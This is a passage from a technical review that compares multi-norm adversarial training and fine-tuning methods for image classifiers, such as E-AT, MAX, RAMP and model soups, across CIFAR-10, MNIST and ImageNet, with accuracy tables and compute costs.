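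| Method | ResNet-18: l2 | ResNet-18: union | ResNet-18: time | WideResNet: l2 | WideResNet: union | WideResNet: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 68.0 | 40.4 | 161 | 66.7 | 45.7 | 925 |
| AVG | 68.4 | 40.1 | 479 | 68.0 | 45.1 | 2,771 |
| MAX | 66.0 | 44.0 | 466 | 65.3 | 47.4 | 2,479 |
| MSD | 65.9 | 43.9 | 306 | 65.6 | 46.9 | 1,554 |
| E-AT | 66.4 | 42.4 | 160 | 66.2 | 46.4 | 921 |

E-AT's l2 accuracy is slightly higher than that of MAX and MSD, although those two methods can train on l2 attacks and E-AT can't. Its union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than MAX's on the ResNet-18 and 1.0 lower on the WideResNet, but it needs only about a third of the computation. Training the ResNet-18 for 80 epochs takes three and a half hours with E-AT and more than ten with MAX.

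Comparing E-AT with SAT, which draws one of the three norms for each batch, isolates the effect of dropping l2, because both methods use the same attacks and take the same time. On the ResNet-18, E-AT's union accuracy is two points higher. The gain comes from l∞, the hardest norm, where accuracy rises from 40.7% to 43.0% because more batches use it. On the WideResNet, E-AT's lead in union accuracy is only 0.7 points, not much more than the variation between runs.

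The comparison with MAX, MSD and AVG is less controlled because E-AT and SAT used APGD in training, including l1-APGD, whereas the other three used ordinary PGD and, for l1, the older SLIDE attack. Training with better attacks might have widened MAX's lead, but probably not by much. The ResNet-18 trained with MAX had a union accuracy of 44.0%, which could not have exceeded its 45.7% accuracy under l∞ attacks unless its l∞ robustness had also improved.

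E-AT's WideResNet result may also be a little high. When Jiang and Singh (2024) reimplemented the method for *RAMP*, a paper on a competing approach, they got a union accuracy of 44.0% instead of 46.4%.

### MNIST, where the hull is too small

The geometry is a reason not to use E-AT on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The usual radii there are 10 for l1, 2 for l2 and 0.3 for l∞. With these radii, the hull contains an l2-ball of radius about 1.7, less than the required 2.

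On MNIST, E-AT had a lower average union accuracy than SAT, at 50.6% against 53.9%. That gap alone would not mean much, because E-AT's results varied by almost four points between runs, but the gap under l2 attacks was clearer, at 56.4% against 65.7%. E-AT's union accuracy was still slightly higher than the 48.7% of the MSD network that Maini and colleagues released.

To fix this, Croce and Hein fine-tuned an l2-trained network with E-AT at larger radii, 14 for l1 and 0.33 for l∞, which raise the hull's l2 radius to about 2.16. After five epochs, union accuracy averaged 56.2%, the best result in the comparison. Training from scratch at the larger radii lowered union accuracy, perhaps because the task was too hard for a network with no initial robustness.

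The small hull may not fully explain the weak l2 result. Tramèr and Boneh found that l∞ training on MNIST makes the first layer ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an l∞ attack cannot raise them above the threshold, but l1 and l2 attacks can by concentrating their budget on a few pixels. Networks trained on all three norms also learned this thresholding. A network that ignores a pixel up to a threshold and then responds sharply is far from affine, so the hull argument is probably unreliable on MNIST even when the radii are suitable.

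### Other radii

Jiang and Singh object that E-AT does not adapt when the radii change. They trained ResNet-18 networks with E-AT on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii, so the hull's size varies across their runs, unlike in Croce and Hein's test. The table lists the networks' accuracies beside the hull's l2 radius, calculated as √(ε1·ε∞). The l2 attacks always had radius 0.5. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under these attacks.

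| l1 radius | l∞ radius | Hull's l2 radius | No attack (%) | Under l2 attack (%) | Share that stayed correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2/255 | 0.31 | 87.2 | 64.1 | 74 |
| 12 | 4/255 | 0.43 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 76 |
| 6 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 79 |
| 9 | 8/255 | 0.53 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 80 |
| 15 | 8/255 | 0.69 | 81.9 | 66.9 | 82 |
| 18 | 8/255 | 0.75 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 81 |
| 12 | 12/255 | 0.75 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 83 |
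| 12 | 16/255 | 0.87 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 85 |

Accuracy against l2 attacks rises almost steadily with the hull's l2 radius, and is similar for different pairs of training radii that give the same hull radius. This fits the geometric argument, although training at larger radii would probably make networks more robust in any case. Accuracy does not drop sharply when the hull radius falls below 0.5. At a hull radius of 0.31, E-AT's l2 accuracy of 64.1% was no worse than the 63.6% that Jiang and Singh measured for MAX, which trains on l2 attacks.

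The objection is strongest when the l2 radius is much larger than the hull's, which is 0.614. At an l2 radius of 1.5, with the usual l1 and l∞ radii, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX and 37.1% for RAMP, and l2 attacks caused nearly all of E-AT's failures. But Croce and Hein's own condition already excludes E-AT at this radius. The condition even seems stricter than necessary, since at l2 radii of 0.75 and 1.0, also above the hull's, E-AT's l2 accuracy was still slightly higher than that of RAMP, Jiang and Singh's own method.

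RAMP also had higher union accuracy at every other setting, but the missing l2 attacks did not cause the gap there. With the l∞ radius doubled to 16/255, E-AT had 18.8% accuracy under l∞ attacks and RAMP had 25.7%, while E-AT's l2 accuracy was nine points higher. E-AT trained too much on l1. The error-weighted sampling should correct some of this, but Jiang and Singh may not have used it. They describe E-AT as random sampling between the two attacks, and the ResNet-18 results they quote for it at the usual radii are those Croce and Hein reported for equal probabilities.

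## Fine-tuning robust models for other norms

Researchers have published many l∞-robust networks, some too large for most groups to train. Croce and Hein found that briefly fine-tuning such a network can make it robust to l1, l2 and l∞ together, or switch its robustness from l∞ to another norm. Either change takes three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

### From one norm to several

Croce and Hein compared multi-norm schemes by fine-tuning an l∞-trained ResNet-18 with each one for three epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at the usual radii, averaged over five random seeds. The last column gives the time for all three epochs on one V100 GPU.

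| Fine-tuning | No attack | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 8 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 24 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 23 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 15 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 8 |

E-AT and MAX reach the same union accuracy, but E-AT takes a third of the time. MSD scores 0.4 points higher, which is less than the variation between E-AT's runs. After three epochs of fine-tuning, E-AT also comes close to the 42.4% it reaches when trained from scratch. MAX and MSD reach about 44% from scratch, so E-AT does well in this comparison partly because three epochs are too few for the other two to reach that accuracy.

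Longer fine-tuning helps a little. In a separate series of runs, E-AT's union accuracy rose from 41.2% after three epochs to 43.2% after fifteen. By then the network classified 84.6% of unattacked images correctly, slightly more than before fine-tuning.

An l∞-trained network is the best starting point on CIFAR-10, probably because l∞ is the hardest of the three norms there. E-AT reached a union accuracy of 40.3% from an l1-trained ResNet-18 and 39.4% from an l2-trained one. Its error-weighted sampling contributed little to these results, since choosing the two norms with equal probability gave 39.6% and 38.9%.

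### Large networks and ImageNet

The savings matter most for very large networks such as Gowal and colleagues' l∞-trained WideResNet-70-16. Three epochs of E-AT raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best figure then reported for CIFAR-10. Its l1 accuracy rose to 58.3% and its l2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its l∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Even three epochs of training took more than eight hours for a network this size.

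Croce and Hein tested the large networks on only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Jiang and Singh repeated the fine-tuning, tested on all 10,000 images, and got a similar result of 51.6%.

Extra training data contributed to the record. Gowal and colleagues had already used some, and Croce and Hein drew half of each fine-tuning batch from a set of 500,000 additional pictures. The much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 50.1% with extra data at both stages, while a WideResNet-34-20 reached 46.2% without any, so the data may well have mattered more than network size.

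On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used radii of 255 for l1, 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l∞. The convex hull of the l1- and l∞-balls with these radii has an l2 radius of almost exactly 2, so this only just meets E-AT's condition for leaving out l2. They used 15 attack steps for l1 and five for l∞ because the l1 attack needs more steps to work well. An epoch took about 13.5 hours.

The best result came from XCiT-S, a small vision transformer that Debenedetti had trained for l∞ robustness. One epoch of fine-tuning raised its union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its l∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4% and its accuracy on unattacked images fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Nobody had reported a multi-norm robust model for ImageNet before.

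In the one controlled comparison on ImageNet, E-AT beat SAT by about two points. An l∞-trained ResNet-50 reached 21.7% with E-AT and 19.4% with SAT, and an l2-trained one reached 23.1% and 21.1%. The l2-trained network was the better starting point this time. At these radii l1 is the hardest norm, and before fine-tuning the l2-trained network had 14.0% accuracy under l1 attacks, while the l∞-trained one had 0.0%.

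### What the robust start contributes

The same fine-tuning works much less well on an ordinary network. Croce and Hein applied E-AT to a ResNet-18 that had not been adversarially trained and compared it with the l∞-trained one.

| Start | Epochs of E-AT | No attack (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| Ordinary | 15 | 76.0 | 40.0 |
| l∞-trained | 0 | 83.7 | 7.7 |
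| l∞-trained | 3 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| l∞-trained | 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 |

After fifteen epochs, the ordinary network had a lower union accuracy than the robust one had after three, and it had lost 18 points of accuracy on unattacked images. Its union accuracy was still rising, by three points over the last five epochs, so it would presumably catch up with enough training, but the procedure would then amount to adversarial training that starts from an already trained network.

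The three epochs cover only the fine-tuning. The l∞-trained ResNet-18 had already undergone full adversarial training, which takes about as long as training with E-AT from scratch. Fine-tuning therefore saves a lot of computation for someone who can download a robust network, but almost none for someone who has to train one first.

The benefit of starting from a robust model can't simply be that it already resists the new norm, because the l∞-trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet classified no images correctly under l1 attack, and one epoch of E-AT raised this to 24.0%. The starting model doesn't need to have been trained against an lp norm either. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 against changes measured by perceptual similarity, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Three epochs of E-AT raised its union accuracy from 27.7% to 42.3%, compared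 with the 41.7% and 43.4% that l2- and l∞-trained ResNet-50s reached.

### Exchanging one norm for another

If only one norm matters, fine-tuning on that norm alone gives higher robust accuracy for it. The table lists the accuracies, in percent, of the large WideResNet-70-16 after three epochs of each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
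| l1 and l∞ (E-AT) | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 |
| l2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| l1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |

The 70.2% accuracy under l1 is almost ten points above the earlier record of 60.3%, although Croce and Hein note that the earlier network was much smaller and trained without extra data. The fine-tuned network also lost nearly half of its l∞ accuracy, so its union accuracy can't be more than 33.9%. Compared with fine-tuning on l1 alone, E-AT is 12 points less accurate under l1 but 20 points more accurate under l∞.

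There is little reason to specialize in l2. Fine-tuning on l2 alone gave 80.0%, close to the 81.7% of a network of the same size that Gowal and colleagues trained for l2 from the start. But E-AT, which uses no l2 attacks, reached 78.2% and was far more robust in the other two norms.

Fine-tuning from l1 to l∞ also worked. After three epochs on l∞ attacks, an l1-trained ResNet-18 reached 44.2% accuracy under l∞, compared with 48.1% for one trained on l∞ from scratch. Its l1 accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.4%, but networks trained only on l∞ have about 6%, so the fine-tuned network kept some of its l1 robustness.

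On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning on l1 attacks raised XCiT-S's accuracy under l1 attacks from 2.7% to 33.9%, about five points higher than with E-AT. Its accuracy under l∞ attacks fell to 25.2%.

### Mixing the weights of specialized networks

Networks fine-tuned from the same start can also be combined. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, took an l∞-trained WideResNet-28-10 and fine-tuned one copy on l2 and another on l1, for ten epochs each. They then averaged the weights of the three networks:

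θ = w∞·θ∞ + w2·θ∞→2 + w1·θ∞→1, with w∞ + w2 + w1 = 1

Here θ∞ is the original network, and θ∞→2 and θ∞→1 are the two copies. The result, called a model soup, is a single network the same size as the original. The weights of these three networks can be averaged because both copies started from θ∞, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a useless network.

A user can trade robustness in one norm for robustness in another by changing the proportions, without further training. With SAT or E-AT, a different trade-off requires another training run. However, the best soup reached a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a network trained with MAX.

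That best soup contained only the l∞ and l1 networks. Croce and colleagues point out that this agrees with E-AT's premise that the two extreme norms are enough. Unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, none in this soup had trained on both norms at the same time. (The l1 copy had trained on l∞ first and on l1 afterwards.) Some soups were also more robust in a norm than the network specialized for it. Mixtures achieved both the highest l2 accuracy and the highest l∞ accuracy, the latter with nine parts of the original l∞ network to one part of the l2 copy.

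Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, also start from an l1-robust and an l∞-robust network, but train the two separately and connect them by a curve through weight space. Each point on the curve is a complete network. They optimize the curve against all three norms, pick four networks from it, and copy three layers of each into a combined network. At each of these layers, a small router chooses one of the four versions for every input.

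The combined network reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, and 39.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The better of the two methods it was compared with reached 15.9% and 37.5%. These results can't be compared with E-AT's because the datasets are different, the l1 radius on the ImageNet subset was 75 instead of 255, and neither E-AT nor Jiang and Singh's RAMP was included in the comparison.

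The union figures are probably also too high. Zhang and Wang designed an l∞ attack that both pushes the router towards the version most specialized for l1 and fools that version. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.6% under this attack and 19.7% under the standard l∞ AutoAttack. If the attack used the same radius, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, below the rival method's 15.9%. AutoAttack was not designed to exploit a router, so its results for such networks need more caution than usual.

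### RAMP and the loss of l∞ robustness

E-AT fine-tuning raises l1 robustness but lowers l∞ robustness, and Jiang and Singh found that much of this loss occurs in the first epoch. They measured it on training images, but Croce and Hein's test results show the same pattern. The l∞ accuracy of their l∞-trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 fell from 50.9% to 46.6% after one epoch and to 46.0% after three.

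RAMP tries to prevent the loss by tying the network's predictions under the two attacks together. For an l∞-trained network, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Attack every image once in l∞ and once in l1.
2. For each image, take the higher of the two losses, as MAX does, and average these into L_max.
3. Select the images that the network still classifies correctly under the l∞ attack.
4. On those images, measure how far the predicted probabilities under the l1 attack (p1) are from those under the l∞ attack (p∞), and add this to the loss.

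The full loss is

L = L_max + λ · KL(p∞ ‖ p1)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ is 0.5 for fine-tuning. The second term is meant to make an image that survives the l∞ attack survive the l1 attack as well.

With three epochs of RAMP, the large WideResNet-70-16 reached a union accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 51.6% in Jiang and Singh's own run of E-AT. The separate accuracies were almost identical for the two methods, at about 54.5% for l∞ and 58% for l1. The gain therefore came from more overlap between the images that failed under each attack, which is what the extra term should achieve.

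RAMP's advantage is less clear when training time is considered, since it runs two attacks per image and takes about twice as long per epoch as E-AT. On the l∞-trained ResNet-18, three epochs of RAMP gave 42.9%, while Croce and Hein had got 43.1% from five epochs of E-AT and 42.6% from seven. RAMP benefits more from long fine-tuning, reaching 44.9% after fifteen epochs, compared with 43.2% for E-AT.

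On ImageNet, the size of RAMP's improvement over E-AT depends on whose E-AT results one uses. RAMP brought XCiT-S to 29.1%, while E-AT reached 23.4% in Jiang and Singh's run and 26.7% in Croce and Hein's. For the l∞-trained ResNet-50, RAMP reached 20.9%, which is higher than the 17.8% in Jiang and Singh's E-AT run but lower than the 21.7% that Croce and Hein published for the same starting network. The two groups used different learning rates, batch sizes and final attacks, so it is hard to say which comparison is fairer. RAMP is probably better on XCiT-S, but by less than the 5.7 points in its paper.

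*S2O* (March 2026) adds to RAMP a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% with the l∞ radius reduced to 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with the l2 radius increased to 1.5. Both gains are small, and the paper reports no error bars. It also gives no union accuracy for the usual radii, so its results can't be compared directly with E-AT's 42%. With the l∞ radius at 2/255, Jiang and Singh had already reached 60.1% by fine-tuning with RAMP alone.

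*Generalist++* (2025) includes E-AT and RAMP among its baselines. However, its "union" is the average of l∞ and l2 accuracy, so it leaves out l1 and isn't a union in the sense used here.

### Attacks outside the lp family

Real attackers need not stay within any lp-ball, so Croce and Hein also tested whether multi-norm training helps against eight attacks of other kinds. Three change a limited part of the image: up to 18 pixels anywhere, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, or a frame one pixel wide. The other five add fog, snow or striped noise, warp the image, or alter its JPEG compression, each in the way that most harms the classifier. The networks were WideResNet-28-10s trained from scratch, so the results may not carry over exactly to fine-tuned ones.

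Under the union of all eight attacks, the E-AT network kept 15.9% accuracy and the MAX network 15.3%. The best network without multi-norm training was the l1-trained one, with 8.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained network, which was meant to resist unseen attacks, kept 8.0%. With 1,000 test images, E-AT's lead over the single-norm networks is well beyond chance, but its lead over MAX is too small to be meaningful.

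Multi-norm training helps mainly by removing the worst weaknesses. The l∞-trained network had 5.1% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 7.3% under the 18-pixel attack, whereas E-AT's lowest accuracy under any of the eight attacks was 30.5%. However, E-AT did worse against fog than an ordinary network, with 34.8% accuracy compared with 47.3%. Its union accuracy was only 15.9%, meaning that at least one attack succeeded on 84% of the images.

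Jiang and Singh ran a similar test with six attacks, in which RAMP kept 26.1%, MAX 24.4% and E-AT 21.9%. These figures are higher than Croce and Hein's because Jiang and Singh left out patches and frames, and allowed half as many changed pixels and half the JPEG distortion.

Multi-norm training does not help with common corruptions, such as blur and noise, which are not optimized by an attacker. The E-AT network classified 71.3% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 79.2% for the l2-trained network and 71.6% for an ordinary one. The gap between E-AT and l2 training mostly reflects E-AT's lower accuracy on clean images, which was 79.1% compared with 87.8%. Each network's accuracy on corrupted images was about 90% of its accuracy on clean ones.
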